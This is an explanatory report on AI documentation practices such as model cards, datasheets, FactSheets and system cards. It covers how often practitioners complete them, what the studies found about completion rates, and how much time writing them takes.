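# Why practitioners are reluctant to complete AI documentation, and what is known about its effort and usefulness

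## What AI documentation asks for, and who asks for it

AI documentation is a structured written account of a dataset, a machine learning model or a whole AI system, and the term also covers the work of producing that account. A typical document gives the developer's name, the data that went into the system, its measured performance, its intended uses and its known weaknesses. Around 2018, researchers began proposing standard templates (fixed sets of headings or questions) for these documents, and many more proposals have followed. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) analysed 37 of these proposals and 22 papers with evidence on how documentation works in practice.

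Many developers leave the forms blank or half done. Knowing what the forms require helps explain why, since developers probably skip "model version" for different reasons than they skip "risks and harms".

### The main forms

The model card is a short document about a single trained model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers attach one, a page or two long, to every model they release. It has nine sections:

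- Model details: who developed the model and when, its version and type, the licence, a contact address.
- Intended use: the main uses and users the developers had in mind, and the uses they consider out of scope.
- Factors: the groups of people, the equipment and the surroundings that might change how well the model works.
- Metrics: the performance measures, the reasons for choosing them, and the decision thresholds.
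- Evaluation data: the test datasets, why the developers chose them, and how they prepared them.
- Training data: the same detail if possible, and otherwise at least the spread of groups in the data.
- Quantitative analyses: results for each factor alone and for combinations, such as older women as well as women and older people.
- Ethical considerations: sensitive data, possible harms, and what the team did about them.
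- Caveats and recommendations: whatever is left over, such as groups missing from the test data.

The proposal centered on reporting results broken down by group. Systematic errors in commercial face recognition had been discovered only after the systems were released, when the people affected complained, and Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to look for such errors before release. They also let writers tailor the sections to the model, so a missing section is not necessarily a failure.

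A datasheet does the same job for a dataset. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) took the idea for *Datasheets for Datasets* from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. The datasheet's questions fall into seven groups that follow a dataset's life: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing (with cleaning and labelling), uses, distribution and maintenance. The January 2020 version has more than 50 questions. Some are quick to answer, such as how many items the dataset contains, but others require the writer to explain how the team verified that a sample is representative, what it paid its crowdworkers, or whether people who consented to the use of their data can withdraw consent. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, and they tell writers to skip any that do not apply. They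 also tested drafts with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when they were grouped in one section, so Gebru and colleagues spread them across the other sections.

*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) proposes documentation for a different product, the AI service that a customer calls over the internet. A speech-to-speech translation service, for example, may combine several models trained on many datasets, none of which the customer sees. The FactSheet is modeled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that its product meets a standard, usually based on its own tests. The FactSheet's items fall under five headings: purpose, basic performance, safety (including fairness and explainability), security, and lineage (a traceable history of the service's data, models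 and versions).

System cards also describe more than one model at a time. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explains that an image classifier may flag harmful posts in one product and help choose recommendations in another, so a card about the classifier leaves out what each product does with its output. Meta's first system card covered how Instagram ranks posts in the feed, and the company hoped that non-experts would understand it. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the concept.

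The name is now a poor guide to a document's length or contents. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, use it for the long technical report they publish at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and covers seven areas of evaluation, including cybersecurity and the model's own welfare. Usage varies even within one company. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) changed "model card" to "system card" on one page of its document for Claude Opus 4.6, and four days later added a changelog entry that mentions the "Opus 4.5 model card".

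Checklists are fixed lists of items to confirm or answer, often before a product launch or paper submission. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, found that most AI ethics checklists consist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the team has a process for assessing its product's risks. They objected that this format makes a complicated decision look like a simple matter of compliance. The first draft of their own fairness checklist listed six to fourteen actions for each of six stages of a product's life. NeurIPS (2026), a large machine learning conference, reminds reviewers that a "no" on its paper checklist is typically not a reason to reject the paper.

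### Four entries for one model

Mitchell and colleagues filled in a card for a real model, the toxicity classifier in Perspective API, a service that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, describe it as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in research. The service will end on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The finished card fits on a single page, but some of its entries take far more work to write than others.

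Model type is the easy field to fill in. The entry is "Convolutional Neural Network", a standard design, listed with the developer, Jigsaw, and the year, 2017. Anyone with access to the training records can copy these facts quickly.

Results by group usually can't be copied from a training log, which tends to hold only one overall figure. A toxicity classifier, for example, may learn to treat the mere mention of a group as a sign of abuse. To check for this, the tester picks identity terms for frequently attacked groups, covering sexual orientation, gender identity and race, and swaps each term into a range of template sentences, some toxic and some harmless. Templates work better than real comments, which often contain a disproportionate amount of abuse aimed at particular groups. The tester then runs the model on the sentences and computes a score for each term.

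The Perspective card reports pinned AUC, a variant of AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. Pinned AUC mixes the comments about one group with a background sample of comments about all groups. This exposes a model that rates everything about gay people as somewhat toxic, even if it ranks those comments correctly among themselves. Version 1 of the classifier scored low on "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". Scores were more even across groups in version 5, after the Perspective team had worked on the bias. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that every new release needs an updated card, which here means running the test again.

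The entry on out-of-scope uses cannot be filled in from logs or tests. The Perspective card rules out fully automated moderation and judgements about specific individuals. To write that, someone had to imagine a newspaper letting the model delete comments unsupervised, or an employer running an applicant's old posts through it, and decide that the developer would not stand behind such uses. Under ethical considerations, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the writer try to identify who might be harmed, how likely the harm is and how severe, and say so if the team considered these questions but could not answer them. Their own card lists five values that guide the Perspective team and adds that, for privacy reasons, the model ignores a user's history, but it does not estimate who might be harmed or how often. The prompt is optional and the card was a demonstration, but the omission suggests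 that the question is hard even for the people who designed the form.

The writer of a model card may know what data the model was trained on but not be free to disclose it. The Perspective card describes its training data as proprietary and outlines it as comments from online forums such as Wikipedia and the New York Times, labeled by crowdworkers. Mitchell and colleagues expected such restrictions and accept a minimal description of the data.

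### Documents and processes, writers and readers

*ABOUT ML* (Raji and Yang, 2019), a project of the non-profit Partnership on AI, treats documentation as both an artefact (the finished document) and a process (the steps people follow to create it). Either can be useful without the other. A card may inform its reader even if the writer learned nothing from filling it in, and a team may change its plans while completing a datasheet that nobody reads.

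This difference explains an early disagreement about automation. Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to reflect on their work, so they oppose automating the answers and ask creators to read all the questions before collecting data, while there is still time to change course. Arnold and colleagues mainly want to inform the customer. They concede that a FactSheet can be laborious to complete, and they expect developers' tools to fill in most of it as the service is developed. Both positions are reasonable given their aims, but whether documentation delivers either benefit is disputed.

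The writer is the person who fills in the form, often an engineer or a data scientist. A reader is anyone who consults the result, such as another developer, a compliance officer or a regulator. Researchers also call the two groups producers and consumers. Arnold and colleagues note that the groups differ in expertise, because data scientists build a service and ordinary software developers use it. The same person or team can be both writer and reader. In an example from Winecoff and Bogen, a compliance team reads the engineers' account of a system and then writes a document telling them the limits on the system's use.

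AI documentation may be meant only for readers within the writer's organisation, in which case it need not be published. Gebru and colleagues want the distribution questions answered before a dataset is shared, even between teams in one company. Raji and Yang note that internal documents can also be longer and more detailed than public ones. Winecoff and Bogen distinguish documentation from transparency, because a company may document a system completely and show outsiders nothing, or publish a document that omits much of what its internal files contain. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from a sparse public card whether a company has detailed internal documentation or none.

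### Who asks for it

Employers were among the first to ask for documentation. Gebru and colleagues report early trials of datasheets in product teams at Microsoft, Google and IBM, and Meta describes model cards at Instagram as a set of checks for unintended consequences before a launch. Hosting platforms apply less pressure. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) observed in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* that Hugging Face, a popular model-sharing site, displays each model's README file under the label "Model Card" without checking its content. The NeurIPS conference (2026) requires authors to complete a checklist on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and societal impact. Customers can also make documentation a condition of purchase, and Raji and Yang give the example of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which is part of government procurement. Regulation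 also calls for documentation from at least some developers. Anthropic lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the regimes its compliance framework covers.

### What the evidence can show

Reluctance is awkward to study because the thing to explain is mostly an absence. Researchers have come at it in several ways.

One way to learn why practitioners are reluctant to complete documentation is to ask them. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, a 2022 study by Heger, Marquis and colleagues, reports interviews with 14 practitioners at a single large technology company. Each participant was interviewed, answered the datasheet questions about a dataset from their recent work, and was then interviewed again. Such interviews can uncover reasons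 that researchers would not have thought to list, in the practitioners' own terms. They cannot establish how common a reason is, and someone who cites lack of time may be giving the most respectable excuse available. Heger and colleagues also caution that the answers do not show how datasheets would fare in ordinary use, because participants received all the questions in one Word document, outside their usual tools and without the guidance on when to answer each. Madaio and colleagues included a wider group, holding interviews and design workshops with 48 practitioners from 12 companies, but people who give up 90 minutes to discuss a fairness checklist are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues.

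These limits carry over to reviews. Winecoff and Bogen chose papers for relevance instead of applying fixed criteria, which works for finding recurring obstacles but provides little evidence of how widespread each one is.

Surveys can quantify opinions, provided that the researchers offered the right options. Bhat and colleagues cite a survey in which 323 software professionals at IBM judged incompleteness and ambiguity to be the most frequent of the documentation problems with severe effects. That survey covered documentation for conventional programming interfaces, so it applies to model cards only by analogy. Surveys also measure how useful people say documentation is, which is separate from whether they open it or act on it.

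In a laboratory study, researchers can observe what people do and isolate the effect of a tool or a prompt. Bhat and colleagues, for example, built DocML, an add-on to the notebook software in which data scientists write and run code, and tested with 16 participants whether it led them to document their models more carefully. But a laboratory study can hardly reproduce the launch deadlines, promotion committees and nervous legal departments that several explanations blame for practitioners' reluctance.

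Artefact studies examine published documents rather than people, and they vary widely in size. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) covers about 32,000 model cards, while Bhat and colleagues, in one part of their study, assessed 50 Hugging Face cards by hand, drawn from the 370 models with more than 5,000 downloads a month. These studies measure completion rates, the share of documents or sections that contain the information the template specifies. They miss documents that companies keep internal, and counting filled sections does not show whether the contents are true. They are weakest on motive, because an empty risks section looks the same whether the writer ran out of time, did not know what to write, had legal concerns or thought the question did not apply.

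## How much of the documentation gets completed

Most publicly shared AI models now come with some documentation, but it usually covers technical facts and leaves out limitations and possible harms. Estimates of how much is missing vary widely, mainly because researchers counted different things. In most counts from open platforms since 2022, however, limitations and harms have been among the topics covered least often.

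### A close reading of 132 documents

Around August 2022, Bhat and colleagues collected 132 documents and reviewed them manually. Fifty described popular models on Hugging Face, 28 came from companies that offer models commercially, and 24 came from developers on the code-sharing site GitHub who chose to write model cards. The other 30, also from GitHub, did not mention model cards and served as a baseline. The researchers first tried to rate how well each document described its model, but their raters disagreed too often, so they used 22 yes-or-no questions instead. These were based on the original model card template and included whether the document explains when to use the model.

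Of the 22 kinds of information, 18 were missing from more than half of the documents. The four exceptions were the model's type, its date or version, its intended uses, and its target distribution (the kind of input it should be able to handle). Only 32% named any use to avoid, and 35% discussed ethics or bias. Fewer than 10% explained how the team had dealt with an ethical issue, and fewer than 10% gave a measurement to support what they wrote about one.

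The scoring was generous in counting vague answers as a yes. A card that introduces a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model" shows that the input should be Dutch text, but not whether the model handles tweets as well as newspaper articles. Nvidia's card for a model that detects people in images is far more useful. It gives the required image size and states that the model may miss objects that are smaller than 10 by 10 pixels or more than 20% hidden. Another company's ethics section said only that the team had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data.

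The scoring was strict about linked material, which raters generally ignored. Of the 132 documents, 45 link to an academic paper without summarising its main points, so some of the "missing" information was publicly available. Bhat and colleagues argue that a research paper is a poor substitute for a card because many people who use a model lack the background to read a paper. This is a fair criticism of the documents, but the gaps don't necessarily show a general reluctance to document, since some of these developers had already described their model at length and may have seen little point in doing it again.

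### Why the "model card" label made no visible difference

Bhat and colleagues compared 50 Hugging Face model cards with baseline READMEs on GitHub and found that they contained similar information on average. This suggests that Hugging Face's automatic "Model Card" label did not encourage fuller documentation. Both groups almost never discussed ethics, which came up in only one of the 50 Hugging Face cards.

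The most likely reason is that developers don't have to do anything to get the label. They can upload a model without seeing the template. Hugging Face published a guide and training materials, but few developers seem to have followed them, and Hugging Face staff wrote at least four of the sampled cards for the creators.

Developers who chose the format themselves did better. Company cards scored highest on 11 of the 22 questions and the voluntary GitHub cards on eight. People who adopt the template unprompted probably cared about documentation already, so these scores don't show that it improves documents. The baseline is also limited to three tasks (object detection, sentiment analysis and face generation). Bhat and colleagues concluded that developers have to be encouraged to document a model while they are still building it, so they created DocML.

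### Counts across Hugging Face

Larger counts rely on software to read the cards. *What's documented in AI?* used a snapshot of Hugging Face from 1 October 2022, when the site hosted 74,970 models, of which 32,111 had a card. The paper gives this share as 44.2%, but its figures work out at 42.8%. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so someone choosing among popular models would usually have found a card. These figures don't show whether the cards helped to attract the downloads, which the same researchers tested in an experiment.

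The cards themselves were very uneven:

| Section | Share of all 32,111 cards | Share of cards for the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The training section is probably filled in most often because much of it is easy to copy. Its most common subject was hyperparameters, the settings of the training run, which the developer already has in the code. The environmental impact section is filled in least often, and the 2% figure overstates how often people wrote one. Of the 639 cards with this section, 542 contained text that matched the template of AutoNLP or AutoTrain, two tools that build a model and write part of its card, so a person may have written the section in the other 97. The evaluation sections tended to give overall scores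 rather than a breakdown by group.

Popular models had fuller cards. Bhat and colleagues found no significant difference between the 100 most downloaded models and the next 270, but the two results are compatible. Even the less popular models in their smaller study had more than 5,000 downloads a month, and a sample of 50 can only reveal large differences.

These figures are out of date, because Hugging Face has grown about fortyfold since October 2022 and more of its models now have cards. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models and found cards for 67%. The median card was about 238 words, and the shortest was 11 characters.

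Part of this increase comes from documentation that software generates automatically. Many models on the platform are derivatives, which developers make by modifying an existing "parent" model, for example by training it further on their own data. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card is on average about twice as long as its derivative's, and that about 30% of derivatives have cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Some developers of derivatives may reasonably expect readers to consult the parent's card, but further training can change how a model behaves, so the limitations described there may not apply to the derivative.

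The most recent count, from mid-2026, is in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026). An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of a model's components and origins. The researchers used a free tool to build an inventory for each of the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, from the information on the model's page. The tool found a licence for 73% of the models, a named dataset for 39%, technical limitations for 17% and an assessment of safety risks for 10%.

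Documentation of licences and training datasets may have improved. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) summarises an earlier count of 159,000 models that found licences for 32% and training datasets for 14%. Part of the difference may come from the 2026 sample, which leaves out rarely downloaded models. Developers described limitations in 17.4% of cards in 2022 and for 16.7% of models in 2026, which shows no similar progress. The two studies used different samples and detection methods, so the close match is partly a coincidence, but the figures give no evidence that developers have become more willing to write about what their models do badly.

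Some of the 2026 figures are hard to believe. The tool found no intended uses, ethical considerations or performance metrics in any of the 97,940 models, yet *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), an analysis of 100 Hugging Face cards, reports evaluation metrics in more than 90% of them. The zeros almost certainly reflect what the tool can extract, a possibility that Erfan and colleagues acknowledge in general terms. The counting rule also makes a large difference. Evaluation appears in over 90% of cards if any metric counts, but in 15% if software has to recognise an evaluation section by its keywords. The samples also differ, but hardly enough to explain such a large gap.

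The gaps are also concentrated in certain models. Erfan and colleagues found documented limitations for 49% of models whose page linked to a paper and named a dataset, but for 7% of models whose page did neither. The average of 17% therefore describes few developers, since some fill in much of the template and a large group fills in almost nothing.

### Leading AI companies

The companies that build the best-known models have staff to write documents and lawyers to review them, but they still leave much undisclosed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each piece of information a company had disclosed about its flagship model. It counted information from any public source, so it measures disclosure in general rather than the completeness of one form. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored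 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Companies scored lowest on the properties of their training data, earning 15% of the points on average, and eight of the 13 earned none. These indicators cover the data's size, languages and subjects, whether outsiders have access to it, and whether they could recreate it. The average was also low for computing power (26%), but much higher for acceptable use policies (69%) and for safeguards that customers can apply (75%).

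This is close to the reverse of the pattern on Hugging Face, where training is the fullest section. A hobbyist who leaves out a model's limitations may not know them, but a company that has spent heavily on training a model surely knows roughly how much data it used, which suggests that it withholds the figure by choice. Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits, which make it risky to describe training data, and to competition over computing power. They add that these pressures can't be the whole explanation, because IBM earned every point for disclosing the data, computing power and other resources behind its model.

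The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but changes in the indicators and in participation make it hard to tell how much of the fall reflects declining openness. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers deliberately made several stricter. The number of companies that submitted reports on themselves fell from 14 to seven, and the researchers compiled the other six 2025 reports from public material. Some of the decline does reflect less openness. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

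There is little sign that companies have disclosed more about their data since then. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable models with downloadable weights and found that none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Companies have made more progress in describing how people use their models. The Partnership on AI judged that progress on this between 2025 and 2026 was significant among the leading organisations and limited in the rest of the field, but it still called public data on AI's impact scattered and incomplete.

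System cards grew to their present length in about two years. Workroom Productions (2026), which writes for software testers, counted six pages of assessment in Anthropic's June 2024 card for Claude 3.5 and more than 200 in its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a collection that summarises the documents for 28 frontier models from nine developers, lists OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words.

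A long card can still leave out whole subjects. In the 2025 index, Anthropic earned 80% of the points for safeguards built into its model and 60% of those for risks, but none for computing power or the properties of its training data. Long cards are also hard to compare. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) notes that developers often test different things, and may use different versions, tools or settings even when they report the same benchmark.

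Other companies published very little about risk. Alibaba, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned none of the five risk points in the 2025 index, and Google, Meta and DeepSeek each earned one. The five points included one for evaluating a model's risks before release and publishing the results at release, so a company that published its report weeks later would not have earned that point. Mistral and xAI have since released models that appear in the Free Systems collection, so their 2025 scores may be out of date.

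### What a blank section can mean

A developer may leave a section blank because they won't share the answer, don't know it, or think the section doesn't apply, or because they have put the answer somewhere else. The transparency index provides rare evidence about the reasons because it asked developers about the blanks.

The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index relied on what companies had already published. The 2024 edition used reports from the companies themselves, which published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The companies evidently already knew many of these answers or could find them when asked. Other information had been missing because the question did not apply. Several companies explained that they had used no human labour to create training data, so they had no wages or working conditions to report.

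Developers also often don't know the answer, even at large companies. A developer that rents its computing power may have to ask its cloud provider how much energy a training run used. Wan and colleagues now generally award the point if the developer says it lacks the figure and names the company that has it. Most templates don't distinguish between reasons for a missing answer. In a datasheet, for example, a reader can't tell whether the writer skipped a question because it didn't apply or neglected to answer it.

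Outright refusals are no easier to interpret, because a count of them does not distinguish between the reasons. Of the 23 companies that Wan and colleagues approached for the 2025 edition, seven declined to take part and two did not respond. Others did not submit their own reports but were scored anyway. One company said it did not consider itself an AI developer, another that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a business selling to enterprises, and a third that its team was too busy. The third reason concerns workload, while the second is closer to a claim that the document has no benefit.

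Nobody has followed up blank sections on Hugging Face on this scale, so why limitations sections are missing is mostly guesswork. One hint comes from an internal Hugging Face study, cited in *What's documented in AI?*, in which users found the sections on limitations and uses the hardest to write. This suggests that at least some of the blanks come from difficulty rather than indifference.

### Text that is present but uninformative or wrong

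Completion rates can also overstate how much is documented, since a section can contain text but no useful information. Erfan and colleagues found a description for 99.99% of models, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions went beyond placeholder text. The tool may have supplied some of those placeholders, so the second figure probably makes developers look worse than it should.

*What's documented in AI?* found that, among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model is not intended for production. Such a warning may protect the developer, but it doesn't identify the inputs that cause the model to fail.

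An informative entry can still be wrong. To check it, a researcher would have to repeat the evaluation or inspect the training data, and the documents seldom give enough detail for either. In the 2025 index, no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model. If the overlap is large, the model may have been trained on the test questions, which would inflate the score reported in even a fully completed evaluation section.

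## The view that filling in the forms takes too much work

Practitioners often say that documentation takes too long, and they have to do it on top of shipping a product. The information they need is spread across scripts, slide decks, old emails and colleagues' memories, so a short question can take an afternoon to answer. Many of the data scientists whom Heger and colleagues interviewed also felt that their code already records how they produced a dataset, which makes a separate document look like a duplicate that will soon be out of date. One participant called the number of questions in a datasheet "just mind-boggling".

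On this view, people skip documentation because it takes too much work, and more of them would complete it if it took less. The amount of work therefore matters, but researchers have collected many complaints about workload and few timings. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of them, while three studies relied on contextual inquiry (watching and questioning people as they work) and two ran controlled experiments.

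### Half an hour to six hours for a datasheet

The most direct figures come from an exercise by Heger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 participants from four teams in two rounds (28 interviews in all) in the summer of 2020. Between the rounds, they gave each participant a 15-page form with 51 datasheet questions and a well-executed example. Twelve participants filled in the form, but two of them described the same dataset in almost identical words, which left 11 datasheets to analyse.

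One participant spent five to six hours on the exercise. The others reported between 30 minutes and three hours.

Only one of the 11 datasheets was consistently detailed, and its writer took five to six hours. Most of the other writers answered the first part of a question and ignored the request to elaborate. For example, many wrote only "Yes" when asked whether, and how, older versions of the dataset would remain available. When participants didn't know an answer, they often left a blank or wrote that they were unsure. Only one asked a colleague to check an answer.

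The range of 30 minutes to three hours is therefore mostly the time needed to write a thin datasheet. A good one would also take time to look up missing facts, question the people who collected the data, and explain the team's jargon to outsiders. It would need revising too. Ten of the 14 participants chose streaming datasets, which grow continuously, although the researchers had wanted static ones. Even the number of items in such a dataset keeps changing, and the exercise described the datasets at only one point in time.

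Other features of the study raised the figures. Participants also had to comment on the questions and note where their team already kept each piece of information. The writer of the detailed datasheet said that answering the questions took only one or two of the five to six hours, and that noting where the information was kept took the rest. The form included questions that didn't apply to the participants' datasets.

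One or two hours is not much to spend on a dataset that a team may use for years. This writer's team already kept short text files on where its datasets came from, which may be why the writer could answer quickly. This is only one person's experience, but it suggests that writing a datasheet takes fairly little work for someone who already has the facts.

### Where the time goes

In *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, Chang and Custis (2022) report that getting the facts is a large part of the problem. They interviewed 24 practitioners, 12 at companies that sell AI platforms, eight at large technology corporations and four at consulting firms. Fourteen were data scientists or machine learning engineers. The sample leaves out people who avoid documentation, since everyone in it already worked on documentation in some way. Even this relatively willing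 group commonly described the work as tedious.

Filling in the forms involves roughly five tasks: finding existing records, calculating any missing figures, asking people for the remaining information, writing it all up, and updating it.

Finding the information needed for the forms can take surprisingly long. *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services* (Hind, Houde and colleagues, 2019) describes an attempt to recover how a data scientist had transformed one training dataset. The dataset had only 1,000 rows and 25 columns, and the data scientist was still available to help, but finding the notebook containing the code took several hours over two days.

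Computing the answers is a nuisance even when the data is at hand. One data scientist told Chang and Custis that for each question about a column of data, they had to go back, write code, run it and copy the result into the document.

Asking other people for information depends on their having time to answer, and sometimes nobody knows the answer. The same data scientist had to go through several people to learn one thing about a single feature (an input variable of a model). Another participant had to go back to clients for missing information, and if the client didn't know either, the entry stayed unknown. Tracing the owners of models and datasets was a major challenge, especially at large companies, because people change teams or leave. One participant described a model that changed many times within a few months before its owner left the company.

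Writing the documentation also takes effort. Engineers struggled to explain technical details to readers without a technical background, and some found it hard to switch between tasks. "If I'm in a coding mode, I lose my language ability," one said. Managers and clients often set aside no time for writing. Some practitioners save time by copying text from existing documents. Winecoff and Bogen found that they sometimes do this even when the original describes a different system, so the copied text may be wrong.

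A team does some of this work only once. It can design one template for all its models, and one datasheet can serve every model trained on the same dataset. Writing probably gets faster with practice. Finding information and asking colleagues start again with each model and get harder as the model ages, and the questions tend to go to the same few long-serving people. The work of computing and updating grows fastest, because it is repeated for every release of every model.

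### Other estimates of the cost

Documentation took much longer in a real project than in the datasheet exercise. In *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency*, Piorkowski, Richards and Hind (2022) followed a healthcare AI organisation that worked on FactSheets for four models over three months. Team members each reported spending between 6 and 24 hours on a model. The organisation finished two FactSheets during the study. Two people reported a combined 39 hours on the first, and three people reported a combined 33 hours on the second.

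These totals include meetings and, for the first model, designing a template with about 25 fields. The second team started from that template and still needed 33 hours, so designing it probably wasn't the most time-consuming part. Much of the extra time compared with the datasheet exercise came from consulting readers. Four of the six team members said that scheduling time with readers added to the effort. One had tried to save time by skipping the initial conversations about what readers needed, and then had to rewrite much of the draft. Piorkowski and colleagues add that it isn't clear whether these hours are unusual for documentation.

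Even a short form can take a lot of work to complete. Hind and colleagues gave nine developers a sample FactSheet with 39 questions and had them write their own. Six of the developers later answered a ten-question version in one-hour sessions with a researcher. They liked the shorter form but still found the task difficult and time-consuming. It kept some of the most laborious questions, including when the model performs poorly and how it scores on bias and robustness. Some documentation is much longer, and specialists in financial services described separate teams that write about 100 pages on a model for regulators.

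Designers of documentation tend to give lower figures, if they give any. In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) proposed a form for describing language datasets, including who the speakers and annotators were. Based on their own worked examples, they estimated that writing one should take no more than two to three hours. This excludes the time needed to collect the information, and they warn that collection takes longer with more speakers and annotators.

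In *Data Statements*, McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024) describe running a later workshop that allowed far more time. More than 30 people met for three consecutive days, with homework in between, so that each team with a dataset could leave with a complete or at least solid draft. The participants were also there to improve the template, so the three days don't measure writing time alone, but the organisers evidently expected newcomers to need more than an afternoon.

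| Source | What the time covers | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heger and colleagues | One datasheet, usually with brief answers | 30 minutes to 3 hours; 5 to 6 hours for one participant | Participants' own reports after an exercise |
| Piorkowski and colleagues | One finished FactSheet, including meetings | 33 and 39 hours | Sum of team members' own reports from a real project |
| Hind and colleagues | Recovering the history of one small dataset | Several hours over two days | Researchers' account of a single case |
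| Bender and Friedman | Writing one data statement with the facts at hand | At most 2 to 3 hours | Designers' estimate from their own examples |
| McMillan-Major and colleagues | A solid draft of a data statement | Three days plus homework | Time that the organisers set aside |

The first three rows describe work that people did, though the first two rely on their memory of how long it took. The fourth is an informed guess, and the last is a timetable. The practitioners' figures date from 2022 or earlier, before engineers routinely used language models to draft text, so the writing itself probably takes less work now. There is a separate dispute about whether software can also do the finding and asking.

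These figures don't subtract the time that a document saves. Gebru and colleagues accepted that datasheets would impose overhead, but thought they might spare dataset creators from answering some one-off questions. In the healthcare study, a regulatory specialist expected the FactSheet to replace three meetings of five or six people each. If that happened even a few times, the time saved would offset much of the 39 hours. But the writers would do most of the work, while the time saved would be spread across the company.

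### What 200 models would cost

Suppose a team of ten people looks after 200 undocumented models, and each person works 1,800 hours a year. The datasheet times are for datasets rather than models, but they can serve as a rough guide.

At 30 minutes per model, the team needs 100 hours, or ten hours per person. At three hours per model, it needs 600 hours, or 60 per person, which is about a week and a half of work. That would be unpopular, but most teams could manage it once.

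Updates change the picture. If each model has a certain number of releases a year, and updating the document takes some fraction of the original time, the first year's work is:

hours = models × hours per document × (1 + releases × fraction)

Suppose there are four releases a year and each update takes half as long as the original. The low estimate then totals 300 hours, less than 2% of the team's time, and the high estimate totals 1,800 hours, which is 10% of the team's time, or a full-time job for one person. These assumptions about updates are invented, and the totals depend heavily on them. With one release a year instead of four, the high estimate falls to 900 hours.

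At 33 hours per model, the figure from the healthcare project, the first round alone would take 6,600 hours, more than a third of the team's year. A team is unlikely to do this for all 200 models, and it probably shouldn't, since many of them may be minor variants or experiments. It could instead spend 33 hours on each of the 20 most important models, or 660 hours in total. Writing brief documents for all 200 at three hours each would take about as long, 600 hours.

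Choosing those models is not always easy, though. Participants from large companies told Chang and Custis that they struggled to decide which of their many models, at varying levels of maturity and impact, to document. Small companies have fewer models but also fewer people to spare. One founder described documentation as a "luxury", and the chief technology officer of a startup said the board would rather pay for another data scientist than for a risk manager.

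The workload argument is therefore fairly weak for a single document about a recent dataset or model, but much stronger for a large collection of older models that change often, especially if one or two people have to document them all.

### Recording facts as they arise

A common reply is that documentation takes so long because people leave it until the end. Winecoff and Bogen recommend writing it during development, because practitioners forget what they did and reconstructing it later is slow and error-prone. The data scientist in Hind and colleagues' example could have avoided most of the two-day search by writing a few lines about the transformations on the day they were made. Hind and colleagues suggest making it easy for developers to post a short description while they are using the relevant tool.

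Many of Chang and Custis's participants already kept rough notes during development and tidied them up at the end of a stage. One consultant recorded parameters and important metrics in a file as they came up, then used the file at the end of the project.

Putting off documentation can make some of it impossible. If nobody records the age or first language of the speakers in a dataset when collecting it, there may be no way to find out later. McMillan-Major and colleagues therefore recommend deciding at the start of a project what information to collect and how, and leaving time for ethics approval where necessary.

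The reply is convincing for new projects, although none of these studies compared how long the two approaches take. Piorkowski and colleagues, however, describe model development as a series of small experiments with frequent false starts, so a team that documents everything as it goes will document a lot of work that it later abandons. Documenting along the way also forces engineers to switch between coding and writing more often. Rough notes seem a sensible compromise, because they take little time to write and the team only has to polish them for the models it keeps.

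Notes can't help with models a company has already built, whose owners may have left. The complaint about workload is most justified for these models. Developers also have to stop to write notes on busy days, when the benefit is months away and will go mostly to other people.

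## The view that documenting is unrewarded and carries risk

A three-hour document is a small job in software development, and engineers regularly spend longer on work their managers notice. This suggests that people also skip documentation because they get little in return for writing it. Documentation mostly saves time for colleagues, customers and whoever inherits the system. It may even harm the writer or the company if a competitor or a court reads it.

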